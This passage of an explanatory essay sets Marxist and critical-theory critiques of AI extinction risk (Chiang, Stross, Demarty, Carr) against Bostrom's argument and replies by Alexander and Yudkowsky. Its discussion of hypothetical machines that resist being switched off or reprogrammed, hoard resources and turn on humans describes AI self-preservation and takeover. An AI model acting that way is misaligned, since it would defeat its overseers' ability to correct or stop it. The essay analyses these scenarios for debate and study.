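# Marxist and Critical-Theory Critiques of AI Extinction Risk

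## The argument for AI extinction risk and Marx's account of capital

Critics of the argument for AI extinction risk include Marxists, critical theorists and post-growth economists, who reject rising GDP as the goal of rich countries. Some of the critics hold that the fear of AI wiping out humanity is really about capitalism. In their view, people who imagine a machine that devours the world in pursuit of one goal are describing the economy they already live in. Others accept that AI is dangerous and blame capitalism for the danger. On the other side, defenders of AI safety think that AI could cause human extinction and that people should work to prevent it, though they disagree with one another about economics. The debate runs from a 2017 essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang to a dispute among socialists in September 2026.

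These exchanges bring together the philosophical argument for AI extinction risk and Karl Marx's account of capital. The argument is a little over twenty years old, and its standard example is a machine that makes paperclips. Marx gave his account in *Capital Volume One* in 1867, where the standard example is a merchant who buys and sells cotton.

### The extinction argument

The argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, discussed what goals such a system might have in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) and laid out the reasoning more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He was concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of what humanity could become.

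The argument begins with a distinction between intelligence and goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any goal. A system could plan better than any human and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating more digits of pi. He calls this claim the orthogonality thesis because he pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other. Bostrom argues that even a very intelligent system might not recognize that counting sand is pointless. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely it is, though he adds that simple goals of this sort would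 probably be easier to build into a machine than human values.

Agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would make none if someone switched it off or reprogrammed it to make staples, so it has a reason to resist both. It also has a reason to gather matter, energy and computing power, because they help with almost any project. The machine would have these reasons even if it felt no fear of death or greed.

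An AI with a limited goal may still keep acquiring resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, and then to check again. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside for the AI and no other action would serve its goal better, it will keep checking and acquiring resources to do so.

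The last step of the argument is that people would be an obstacle to such a system, because they can switch machines off and they occupy a planet full of useful material. Bostrom writes, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." A system that calculates pi might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits and turn on them once it expects more digits from destroying them, so its earlier cooperation would not guarantee their safety.

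The paperclip maximiser, now the best-known illustration of the argument, appears in two short passages of the 2003 paper. In one, Bostrom uses it as an example of a completely arbitrary goal, which the machine would resist any attempt to change. In the other, he describes how a "well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, leading the superintelligence to turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The story has no company, no customers and nobody who makes a profit. The fault is misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it.

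The argument for extinction risk shows that a superintelligence with the wrong goal could destroy humanity without malice, provided that someone builds a system that pursues its goal single-mindedly, that its makers get the goal wrong, and that it becomes too powerful to stop. In support of the last condition, Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would out-plan its opponents and invent technologies they lack, and that the step from roughly human ability to far beyond it might take days. He was more guarded in 2012, when he wrote that an agent without an easy way to expand may find expansion not worthwhile, and that one facing rivals of similar power may have to behave quite differently. He added that an agent might even change its own goals, for example to become a partner that others can trust. The argument identifies a tendency and some conditions under which it would be fatal,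 but does not show how likely those conditions are.

Retellings of the paperclip story tend to omit two other points in the 2003 paper that bear on the dispute with Marxists. Bostrom counted it as a failure in its own right if the creators of a superintelligence built it to serve a small group, such as themselves, instead of humanity in general. He also thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help against other existential risks, such as wars fought with advanced nanotechnology.

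### Money that has to grow

Capital, in Marx's sense, is money or other assets that an owner uses to gain more of the same. Marx shows what is distinctive about it by comparing a peasant with a merchant. The peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, because a commodity (a thing produced for sale) is exchanged for money, which is then exchanged for another commodity. The merchant buys 2,000 lb of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where the stroke after the second M marks the extra £10.

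The peasant's exchange makes sense even if the corn and the clothes are worth the same, because they have different uses. The merchant starts and ends with money, which differs only in amount, so the exchange is worth the trouble and the risk only if the second amount is larger. Marx calls the increase surplus-value. Later in the book he traces it to workers' unpaid labour, because the owner buys their capacity to work for less than the value of what they produce.

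The peasant's transaction also reaches a natural end once the peasant has clothes, but the merchant's does not. £110 is as limited a sum as £100, so the merchant has the same reason to enlarge it. If the merchant earns 10% a year and always reinvests the whole sum, £100 becomes £259 after ten years, £1,083 after 25 and about £11,700 after 50. A merchant who instead spends the £10 profit each year will have enjoyed £500 worth of goods after 50 years and still own £100. Real investments seldom grow so smoothly, but the example shows the feature that interested Marx, which is that no sum counts as enough. If the growth stops, the cause lies outside the circuit, such as a crash, a law, a shortage of cotton or workers, or an owner who prefers a quiet life. In a footnote, Marx credits the contrast to Aristotle, who distinguished household management, which needs only a limited quantity of goods,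 from the art of making money, which has no limit.

Marx uses "accumulation" to mean turning profit back into capital so that capital grows. He grants that owners deliberately choose how much profit to spend and how much to reinvest, and he describes how Manchester's manufacturers went from frugality early in the eighteenth century to carriages and luxury by its end. But competition limits the choice. If two cotton mills make equal profits, and one owner buys faster machines and cuts prices while the other buys a carriage, the second mill will be losing customers to the first within a few years, and its owner may lose the mill as well. Marx writes that competition confronts each capitalist with the laws of the system as "external coercive laws", and that an owner has to keep extending capital merely to preserve it. An owner who cares only for the family's comfort therefore has much the same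 reason to accumulate as one who loves money. The pressure is weaker on a monopolist, who can spend more of the profit.

Marx attributes the capitalist's limitless pursuit of wealth to a social mechanism "of which he is but one of the wheels", rather than to greed. The miser also loves wealth without limit, but Marx treats this as a personal quirk. Marx also saw some good in the results of accumulation, because it drives production forward and so creates the material conditions for a society in which every individual can develop freely.

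Marxist writing on AI repeatedly uses a phrase from the fourth chapter of *Capital*, where Marx calls value (roughly, what a commodity is worth in exchange) an "automatic subject". The phrase is in the German original, but the old English translation has "automatically active character" instead. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, notes that recent critics have come to widely assume the analogy between capital and such a subject. In philosophy, a subject is something that acts and stays the same through its changes. When a merchant's £100 becomes cotton and then £110, value persists and grows through these changes. It is automatic because the movement starts again each time from its own result and does not depend on any particular owner. If an owner dies or sells up, the capital can continue in other hands.

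Marx did not believe that money has a mind. In his account, consciousness and will come from the owner, whom he calls "capital personified". He is mocking when he says that value has an "occult quality" of adding to itself and that it lays golden eggs. He closes the chapter by saying that M–C–M′ is capital as it appears in buying and selling. People at work, and the terms on which they work, lie behind that appearance. The phrase is best read as describing a social process that acts on its participants as though it had an aim of its own.

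Marx's description of capital bears a striking resemblance to the paperclip maximiser, but there are also striking differences. A paperclip company makes paperclips only as long as it can sell them, while Bostrom's machine keeps every one and so would fail as a capitalist by Marx's standard. The two writers also explain the lack of a limit differently. Marx attributes it to the kind of goal, since the desire for clothes can be satisfied but the desire for more money cannot. Bostrom argues that even a goal with a clear end, such as making 32 paperclips, could lead a powerful enough agent to gather resources without end.

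### Fetishism, naturalisation and ideology critique

Marxists apply three further concepts to the fear of AI. The first is fetishism, which for Marx means treating a power that comes from social relations as if it belonged to things. A diamond's value seems to be a property of the stone, like its hardness, but Marx remarks that no chemist has ever discovered exchange value in a diamond. The diamond has a price because people produce goods separately and meet through the market, where their relations with one another take the form of relations among their products. Marx compares this to religion, in which beings that people have invented seem to lead lives of their own.

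The power a fetishist attributes to a thing may be real. A fall in the price of corn can ruin a farmer who knows that people make prices, and Marx himself holds that under capitalism production "has the mastery over man" and not the other way round. The fetishist is wrong about where the power comes from. A critic who accuses AI researchers of fetishism is therefore saying that they credit a machine with a power that belongs to the people and institutions around it. That accusation does not imply that the machine is harmless.

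Naturalisation is presenting a social arrangement that people could change as if it were a fact of nature. A manager naturalises a decision by announcing redundancies with the words "the market has turned", as if describing the weather. Marx accused the economists of his day of treating economic forms specific to one period of history as a "self-evident necessity imposed by Nature". He responded by pointing to societies that did without those forms. A medieval serf, for example, knew exactly how much of the year's labour went to the lord, and no market price disguised it. Applied to AI, the charge is that a story in which any intelligent agent would expand without limit makes the expansion of companies look like a law of reason.

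Ideology critique explains a belief by the social position it comes from or the interests it serves. Marx quotes a spokesman for manufacturers in the 1820s who held that employers should keep wages to a minimum to make workers industrious. A critic of ideology will point out that the people who held this belief paid the wages, which explains much of why it was popular in Manchester. This explanation does not establish whether low wages make people work harder, which would require studying workers.

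Critics who use this method seldom criticise only a belief's origins. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, take from the philosopher Raymond Geuss three ways to criticise an ideology. An epistemic critique faults how people form and spread the belief, a functional critique faults its effects, chiefly its support for an unjust social order, and a genetic critique faults how it came about. Buchanan and Levinson also ask how critics of ideology, who live in the same society as everyone else, can know that their own critique is free of the distortions they criticise. The question is especially difficult for purely genetic arguments, because if a belief were false merely because a social position produced it, the Marxist's own beliefs would be false too.

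Ideology critique is one of the main tasks of critical theory. In the narrow sense, critical theory means the Frankfurt School, a tradition of philosophers and social scientists that began in the 1930s at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt and revised Marx with the help of Sigmund Freud, Max Weber and Friedrich Nietzsche. In a wider sense it includes feminist theory, critical race theory and other work that serves movements for emancipation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), most accounts of the narrow sense go back to a 1937 essay in which Max Horkheimer, the institute's director, contrasted critical theory with theories that take the existing social order as given. A critical theorist examines the setting in which a theory arose, including the critic's own, and wants the results to help people free themselves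 from domination. A critical theorist would therefore naturally ask who makes the extinction argument, where they work and who pays them.

### Five claims about the fear

Participants in the dispute often slide from one kind of claim to another, sometimes in a single sentence. Five need separating:

- Origin: where the fear comes from. For example, engineers fear ruthless machines because they have spent their careers in ruthless companies.
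- Resemblance: what the feared thing is like. For example, a paperclip maximiser behaves like capital.
- Cause: what produces the danger. For example, competition for profit drives companies to build AI systems that they cannot control.
- Function: whom the talk of danger serves. For example, warnings of extinction make a company's product sound powerful and draw attention away from its treatment of workers.
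- Reality: whether the danger exists. For example, a superintelligence with the wrong goal would in fact be able to kill everyone, and there is a serious chance that someone will build one.

Claims about origin, resemblance and function can all be true whether or not the danger is real. A man whose childhood home burned down may worry about the wiring in his flat for that reason alone, but an electrician may still find the wiring faulty or sound. Judging a belief true or false by its source is known as the genetic fallacy. In *The Real World of Ideology*, McCarney (1980) argues from what he takes to be Marx's own position that defining ideology by its social origin commits this fallacy. Function doesn't settle whether a danger is real either, since a firm that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire even though fires do happen. McCarney also warns against confusing function with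 origin, because an idea can serve the interests of a class without having been produced by those interests. As for resemblance, the number of cases early in an epidemic can follow the same equation as the growth of the merchant's reinvested £100, but this has no bearing on whether there is a virus.

A defender of AI safety and a sceptic could both accept the Marxist claims that the paperclip story came out of a capitalist culture, that the machine in it behaves like capital, and that AI companies find the story useful. The defender could still think every step of Bostrom's argument is sound, while the sceptic rejects the first.

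Origin and function are still relevant to what one should believe. Many people cannot assess the technical case and rely on experts. If the experts who warn of extinction gain from the warning, their word deserves less weight, and the same goes for experts who gain from reassurance. But an expert's motives are no reason to discount an argument whose steps a reader can check, and people who distrust Bostrom can check the steps of his.

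The claim that capitalism causes the danger is different, because it presupposes that the danger exists. Anyone who makes it takes on part of the burden of showing that AI is dangerous. It is also the claim for which Marx supplies the most direct mechanism. An AI company that stops for a year to test its system while a competitor carries on risks the fate of the mill owner who bought the carriage. Yet the danger could be real even if capitalism is not its cause, or not its only cause. Bostrom's well-meaning programmers make a mistake in specifying a goal, and programmers in a state laboratory or a workers' cooperative could make the same mistake without any competitors. A critic who calls the danger a fantasy and also blames capitalism for creating it must mean two different dangers, perhaps extinction in the first case and mass unemployment in the second.

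## Ted Chiang's claim that fear of AI is fear of capitalism, and Scott Alexander's reply

In December 2017 BuzzFeed News published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang (2017) compares the machine in the extinction argument with Silicon Valley's technology companies, and concludes that the people who fear the machine have described themselves. He never mentions Marx. The following month Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who thinks the danger from AI is real, published a scornful reply.

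### The strawberry-picking AI

Chiang starts with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In the summer of 2017, Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization. Earlier that year, he had given *Vanity Fair* an example much like Bostrom's paperclip story. An AI whose task is to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, and it might decide that the best way to do so is to destroy civilization and cover the Earth with strawberry fields, even though it bears people no ill will.

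Chiang writes that most people find the story absurd, yet a surprising number of technologists take it seriously. He suggests that this is because they are used to organisations that behave this way. Every start-up, he argues, wants to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. People who believe in the danger insist that nobody could simply switch a superintelligence off. Chiang sees in this the attitude of founders who never ask for permission and only want to know who could stop them.

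Chiang also offers a reason why technologists believe the story, which the likeness alone would not explain. He says superintelligence is "such a poorly defined notion" that one could picture it in almost any form with equal justification, such as a kindly genie that solves all the world's problems or a mathematician that spends its time on theorems no human can follow. Silicon Valley pictured "no-holds-barred capitalism". If nothing in the idea of superintelligence favours that picture, the reason for choosing it must lie in the people who chose it. This is a better argument than the plain genetic fallacy, because Chiang claims both that the fear has a suspicious source and that it has no other support.

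Chiang used to find it odd that an AI clever enough to outwit humanity could not do what almost every adult has done, and step back to ask whether its course of action was a good idea. He calls this ability insight. Then he noticed that corporations lack it too. The people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, and it wears the ability away by teaching them to put the market's judgement of what is good in place of their own. (Whether a corporation is itself a kind of superintelligence is a question that other writers have taken much further.)

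Chiang thinks the fears are probably sincere, and he rejects the suspicion that companies spread them on purpose. A distant AI threat would be a convenient distraction for Facebook, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang adds that the fears' sincerity "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He thinks they reflect technologists' inability to conceive of moderation as a virtue. His own worry in 2017 was the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

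Chiang's essay ends by calling on companies to recognize the consequences of what they do, but "not to abandon capitalism completely". Marx would have doubted that this could work. A mill owner who stops expanding because he sees the harm to the town will lose customers to one who keeps going. Chiang has said that capitalism fails to reward insight, so his appeal will work only if something changes what companies are rewarded for. The obvious candidate is regulation, which he complains earlier in the essay is lacking.

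### The end of the world and the end of capitalism

Near the end, Chiang cites a saying popularized by the American Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Chiang finds it unsurprising that Silicon Valley's capitalists would rather not think about capitalism ending, but he is surprised that the apocalypse they imagine is unrestrained capitalism disguised as a machine. He writes that they have unknowingly made "a devil in their own image".

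*Fredric Jameson's capitalist horror show* (Hatherley, 2024) traces both versions of the saying to Jameson, though people often credit it to the philosopher Slavoj Žižek or the critic Mark Fisher. In the first version, from 1994, Jameson contrasted the breakdown of late capitalism with the "thoroughgoing deterioration of the earth and of nature", which is a real danger. People who can imagine a ruined climate more easily than a different economy may lack political imagination, but that does not make them wrong about the climate. The saying therefore does not help Chiang show that a feared catastrophe will not happen.

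The second version of the saying appears in Jameson's *Future City* (2003), which attributes it to "someone" and immediately revises it. Jameson is discussing the architect Rem Koolhaas's writing on "Junkspace", the malls and airports that spread across the world and decay as they spread. He sees in it an "attempt to imagine capitalism by way of imagining the end of the world". Chiang made nearly the same revision fourteen years later, but Jameson regards it as a method. Science fiction takes "a single baleful tendency" and enlarges it until it blows the present apart, which Jameson hopes will let people imagine a different future again. In Chiang's account, technologists also enlarge a tendency, but they don't recognise it as capitalism's.

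Chiang made the claim more broadly in March 2021 on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast, in the episode *The Author Behind 'Arrival' Doesn't Fear AI* (2021). Klein asked him what lay behind the worry that superintelligent machines would kill everyone. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same was true of most fears of technology. He asked Klein to imagine a world run on Denmark's principles, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people in that world would worry much less about a new technology. He argued that technology has no built-in tendency to put people out of work, and that companies lay people off to cut costs, with technology as one way of doing it.

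The Danish example works well for unemployment. A translator in the United States whose employer replaces her with software may lose her income and health insurance, and she would lose much less in Chiang's imagined world. But Klein had asked about extinction, and a superintelligence that turned Denmark into strawberry fields would kill the Danes however good their welfare state was. To apply the example to extinction, Chiang would have to argue that a world like Denmark would be less likely to build such a machine. That is plausible if competition for profit pushes companies to take risks, but it is a claim about what causes the danger, so Chiang would have to accept that the danger exists.

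Klein (2023) returned to the remark two years later in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, adding that there is plenty to worry about when the state controls technology, too. Chiang kept his attention on companies, asking in a *New Yorker* essay how to keep AI from becoming another McKinsey (the consulting firm) and serving businesses as "capital's willing executioners" (quoted in Schneier, 2023, *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*). Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer have since drawn on Chiang in their book *Why We Fear AI*.

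### Alexander's three objections

Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts that the feared machine resembles capitalism and explains that both are optimisers, processes that push relentlessly towards one kind of result. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability. An optimiser can override what people care about even when the relevant knowledge is available to it. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A future superintelligence might likewise have knowledge of human values but no incentive to act on it.

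If that is right, the likeness is what one would expect and gives no reason to think that the machine will never exist. Alexander compares Chiang to someone who notices that a fusion power plant would closely resemble a star, declares that stars are the real fusion plants, and concludes that there will be no fusion power in the future.

The comparison weakens Chiang's argument more than Alexander points out. The sun is evidence that fusion works, and corporations are likewise evidence that something can be highly capable and still ignore what people value. Chiang supplies this evidence himself. He thought it strange that a brilliant AI would never step back from its goal, but then found that corporations staffed by people with insight don't step back either, so the AI's behaviour should no longer seem strange. Chiang still writes at the end that a superintelligence "ought to realize" that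 covering the planet with strawberries is in nobody's interest, including its own. But if its only goal is to pick strawberries, the fields are in its interest. One of Alexander's readers, who comments as Sniffnoy, pointed out that people know evolution shaped them to leave descendants but don't feel bound to leave as many as they can. A machine could likewise understand what its makers intended and not care.

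Alexander next criticizes the use of projection, which means unconsciously attributing one's own traits to other people. Chiang does not use the word, as Alexander admits, but his claim that Silicon Valley imagined a devil in its own image describes a case of it. Drawing on his psychiatric practice, Alexander warns that amateurs use the idea to dismiss real complaints. In his example, a patient says she thinks her husband hates their children, somebody suggests that she may unconsciously hate them herself, and the husband turns out to be abusing them. Alexander then invents his own examples of projection. In one, Einstein imagined super-stars in outer space that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists suck up money that should go to the humanities. In another, Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined molecules because they worked closely together.

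These jokes illustrate a serious point about evidence. If a clever critic can find a likeness between a theory and its inventors nine times out of ten, whether or not the theory is true, then finding one doesn't change the odds that the theory is true.

Besides the joke about DNA, Chiang can cite conduct that shows the attitude he describes, such as Uber's car loans. His explanation can also be tested, because if start-up culture produces the fear, the fear should be most common among people steeped in that culture. Alexander's last objection is that the theory did not start in Silicon Valley. It came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who, Alexander thinks, was then living in Chicago. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Alexander finds it hopelessly weak to argue that many people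 in Silicon Valley believe it too. He compares this to Hollywood, where plenty of celebrities speak out about global warming and some awful things go on, but nobody concludes that the real problem is Hollywood and the climate is fine.

Alexander's history refutes the idea that Silicon Valley invented the fear. But Chiang mainly asks why technologists believe the story, and they could believe it for the reasons he gives no matter who told it first. He could also extend his claim to Oxford philosophers, since they live under capitalism too. Alexander's history does not answer this broader claim, but capitalism in general cannot explain why some people who wrote about AI in those years were afraid and others thought the danger was nonsense, because nearly all of them lived under capitalism.

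### Is superintelligence too poorly defined to fear?

Several of Alexander's readers thought that he had attacked an argument Chiang never made. One of them, komponisto, took Chiang to be saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons tech billionaires think AI is dangerous, which doesn't imply that AI is safe. Another, danielsodash, described Chiang's view of AI as neutral or even complacent, and proposed worrying about both AI and capitalism. They are right about Chiang's main purpose, and Alexander overstates when he says that Chiang uses the analogy to prove the fears absurd. But Chiang does take a side on AI, because he says that nobody needs to worry about Google's DeepMind research division.

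One of Chiang's two reasons for being unworried is the state of the technology in 2017, when the program AlphaGo Zero could become the world's best Go player in days but no robot could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs. In the 2021 interview he expected software to advance in stages, from something simpler than an amoeba to the equal of an ant, a mouse, a dog and then a chimpanzee. Instead, language models were soon writing essays and computer code without first learning to get around a house as well as a dog can.

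Chiang's other reason is that superintelligence is too poorly defined to favour one form over another. Alexander wrote in a comment under his own post that he would answer an argument about AI itself if Chiang ever made one, and the commenter Sniffnoy replied that this was one.

The sentence is half right. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human. The definition doesn't specify how much more intelligent, or what such a mind would want, so the genie, the mathematician and the strawberry picker all fit. Bostrom would agree that a superintelligence could have such different goals, since this is his orthogonality thesis. But he derives the danger from instrumental convergence, not from the definition, and Chiang's mathematician illustrates this. A reader called MrBubu remarked that if he cared only about proving theorems and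 had the power, he would turn the atoms of other people's bodies into more brain for himself. Chiang would need to dispute instrumental convergence to answer Bostrom, but he does not mention it.

Even if Chiang is right that his three pictures are equally justified, the strawberry picker has a one in three chance of being the true one, which would make AI by far the most dangerous thing anyone has ever proposed to build. Not knowing what a superintelligence would be like is a reason to be unsure whether it would kill people, rather than a reason to think it would not.

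Some of Chiang's critics made the opposite mistake. A reader called petealexharris argued that if superintelligence could equally well take any of a billion forms, only someone who lacked imagination would think most of them safe. But the estimated risk depends on how one counts the forms. Sorting them into "safe" and "unsafe" and treating the two as equally likely gives a risk of one half. Listing a billion possible goals, nearly all of them indifferent to human beings, gives a risk close to one. Neither figure is evidence of the actual risk, because engineers do not choose a machine's goals at random. They try to build something useful, and the risk depends on how often and how badly they fail.

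Only Chiang's point about moderation survives. Instrumental convergence is lethal only in a system that pursues its goal without ever deciding that it has done enough. Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips shows that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, but the AI in that example loses nothing by checking its work endlessly. A system that also tried to limit effort or disruption would stop sooner. People who admire companies that never stop may well assume too quickly that any intelligent machine would behave the same way, and they may also build one that does. A reader called yodelyak argued in the comments that Chiang's worries about capitalism are part of the problem of AI risk, because the most likely builders of a runaway AI are corporations that put money above everything else. On this reading, Chiang's worries are a reason to take the danger more seriously.

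Chiang later argued more directly against the extinction scenario. In a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, which Olsen summarises in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he considered the idea that programs could design better versions of themselves without end, and found it less plausible the more he examined its assumptions. His argument bears on whether a machine could become too powerful to stop in a matter of days, but it would not rule out one that became so over many years, with people doing most of the improving.

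### People as the maximisers

Two later writers also find capitalism in the paperclip story, but they put people in the machine's place. Paul Demarty wrote *Diabolus ex machina* (2023) for the *Weekly Worker*, a British communist newspaper, after Musk and others signed an open letter that year calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. In his version of the story, a paperclip manufacturer tells its AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI improves the factories, gambles the firm's money on the stock market, buys up the world's steel companies and then its mines, and finally kills everyone for the iron in their blood. Demarty objects to the implication that human beings would not do such a thing, rather than to the idea that a machine would. He writes that capitalist businesses are "already paperclip maximisers", which pursue irrational aims by ever more rational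 means.

Bostrom's version has no company in it, so Demarty's finding capitalism in the story is less of a discovery than it appears. His retelling also undermines his main claim about AI, that it will only ever have the goals people give it and that the market controls those people. The AI in his story pursues the goal its owners set. Nobody told it to kill anyone, but it kills everyone because the instruction left out nearly everything its owners cared about. This is misalignment, which can occur even when an AI follows its instructions.

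Demarty accepts that AI could make existing dangers much worse. His simple solution to the thought experiment is not to invent the paperclip AI, and many defenders of AI safety would gladly agree. But if one company declines to build it, a competitor may go ahead, so Demarty wants more than Chiang's rethink. He wants an economy that organises production around human needs and under democratic control. Such an economy would remove the competitor, but if the democratic planners wanted a powerful machine, engineers would still have to write an instruction it could follow without disaster.

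The technology writer Nicholas Carr argues that AI itself is the paperclip. *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes Carr's essay of the same name, in which he suggests reading Bostrom's story as a fable about "people making AIs". Carr writes that people are caught in the story's scenario, "madly harvesting the world's resources" to improve AI. His example is Musk, who warned about the strawberry picker in 2017 but, in Carr's telling, came to act like one. In early 2026, Musk announced a merger of his AI company xAI with SpaceX and said that in the long term AI could only keep growing in space.

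Carr's version has the advantage of not requiring superintelligence, so readers can check it against power stations, data centres and balance sheets. But it exaggerates, because the people who build AI differ from Bostrom's machine in important ways. They run out of money, quarrel with one another, answer to courts and voters, and want things besides more AI. Carr calls Musk's plan "exactly what Bostrom predicted", but Bostrom was predicting what a machine with a badly chosen goal would do once nobody could stop it. Reading the story as a fable does not refute that prediction. If Carr is right about the builders, the prediction becomes more worrying, because people who cannot stop making AI more powerful are unlikely to spend long considering the goals they give it.

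## Corporations and markets compared with superintelligent machines

Chiang argued that corporations behave like the superintelligent machines that Silicon Valley fears. Other writers go further and say that corporations are such machines. In their view, misaligned superintelligence is not new, and people can learn how it behaves by studying the history of companies. Defenders of AI safety have mostly replied that companies are too slow, too divided and not clever enough to show how a superintelligent machine would behave.

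### Stross's slow AIs

Charles Stross, a British science-fiction writer, made the best-known case for this view in a keynote speech to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018). He said that AI arrived between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". In 1844, a British law let anyone register a company for a fee. A registered company is a legal person. It has goals, can outlive everyone who works for it, and replaces employees much as a body replaces its cells.

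Stross came across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the speech, and said he had been making the same point since 2010. He also uses Musk's companies as examples. He describes Tesla as a battery maximiser, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats, and says SpaceX maximises the payload it puts into orbit. In his account, both are designed to maximise returns to shareholders, even if this overheats the planet the shareholders live on. According to Boing Boing (2017), Stross meant that business leaders project their fears of their own companies onto computers. Stross does not go quite that far. He calls Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind" and spends most of the speech on what companies do.

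Stross borrows the idea of instrumental convergence to explain why companies with very different products behave alike. Whatever a company makes, it needs revenue to avoid bankruptcy or takeover by a bigger company. He compares revenue to breathing. The comparison explains why a company needs some money, but not why it should need more every year, since no mammal tries to maximise its breathing. Marx's account of competition explains the need for growth. Stross also treats cars as a carmaker's goal and money as the means. Marx would reverse this order, because his capitalist makes cars in order to make money and will stop making them if something else pays better.

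Stross's most detailed example is the motor industry. He describes it, together with oil, road-building and insurance, as a "paperclip maximizing ecosystem" that kills about one and a quarter million people a year in accidents. Nobody involved wants the deaths, which are a side effect of selling cars. The companies spend money on lobbyists, and on bribes when they can get away with it, to obtain laws that suit them. But Stross also credits regulation with seat belts and crumple zones, and he concedes that real companies have several aims, including whatever their current bosses want. He argues that regulation fails when regulators come from the industry they regulate, or when technology changes faster than they can respond. For example, the European Union's rule on cookie notices took effect in 2011, when websites already had many other ways to track their visitors.

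Stross predicted from this history that companies would use machine learning for profit, faster than regulators could respond. He expected that within a decade almost anyone would be able to fake a realistic video of a person they disliked, and he was right. He also warned of propaganda aimed at individual voters, apps engineered to be addictive, and a game that would lead its players to commit mob violence. These dangers come from people and companies with powerful tools. He saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming, and in the speech as delivered he joked that an AI with a human-like mind would sit on the sofa and watch the Super Bowl. That judgement has held up poorly, because companies now sell AI agents that work through long tasks with little supervision. His warnings about companies do not depend on it, but they don't address what a machine would do if the company that built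 it lost control of it.

### Benthall on organisations that make themselves smarter

Sebastian Benthall applied the comparison to self-improvement, the part of the extinction argument that Stross dismisses. His post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many readers take the danger from AI seriously. It restates the argument that machines are getting smarter, that a smart enough machine will set about making itself smarter still, and that such a machine is unlikely to be friendly unless people take precautions. Benthall then replaces the machines with organisations, meaning groups of people together with the computers they use. Economists already treat organisations as having preferences, and organisations are powerful at getting what they prefer. They also try to become smarter by hiring analysts, buying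 software and, if they can raise the money, paying for AI research.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an institute that studied the dangers of AI, had told Benthall that organisations do not count as superhuman intelligences. By his definition, such an intelligence is at least as good as people at nearly every skill, and organisations are not usually the best at writing novels or proving theorems. He added that the human brains in an organisation have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that organisations have warehouses full of computers too.

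If only relevant skills count, a pocket calculator is superintelligent, because it beats everyone at arithmetic. Benthall is right that novels are irrelevant, but a system that could defeat humanity would need to be better than its opponents at planning, persuading and reacting quickly, whatever its goal. His reply about computers is stronger, and has grown more convincing since he made it, because AI companies now use their models to help write the code for the next ones. But the more an organisation's growing intelligence comes from its computers, the less it works as a familiar precedent for machine intelligence, and the more it becomes an example of the process that worries defenders of AI safety.

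Benthall's title says there is a reason not to worry, but his post breaks off after he concludes that people should worry about any smart organisation whose motives are "mean". One reader objected that organisations are very unlike AIs and gain less and less from growing. Another replied that organisations "rule the world anyway".

### What 10,000 employees can and cannot do

Yudkowsky replies to the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed. He goes through a list of abilities that would make an AI dangerous and asks which of them a corporation has. Because a corporation consists of people, it has general intelligence, understands its own situation in the world, and can understand people well enough to deceive them. But outsiders can usually follow what it is doing, and can often see a better way for it to reach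 its own goals. It also rarely tries to improve how it thinks. Yudkowsky's example is that very few companies have set up an internal prediction market, in which staff bet on whether projects will succeed. This may be because the results embarrass overconfident managers.

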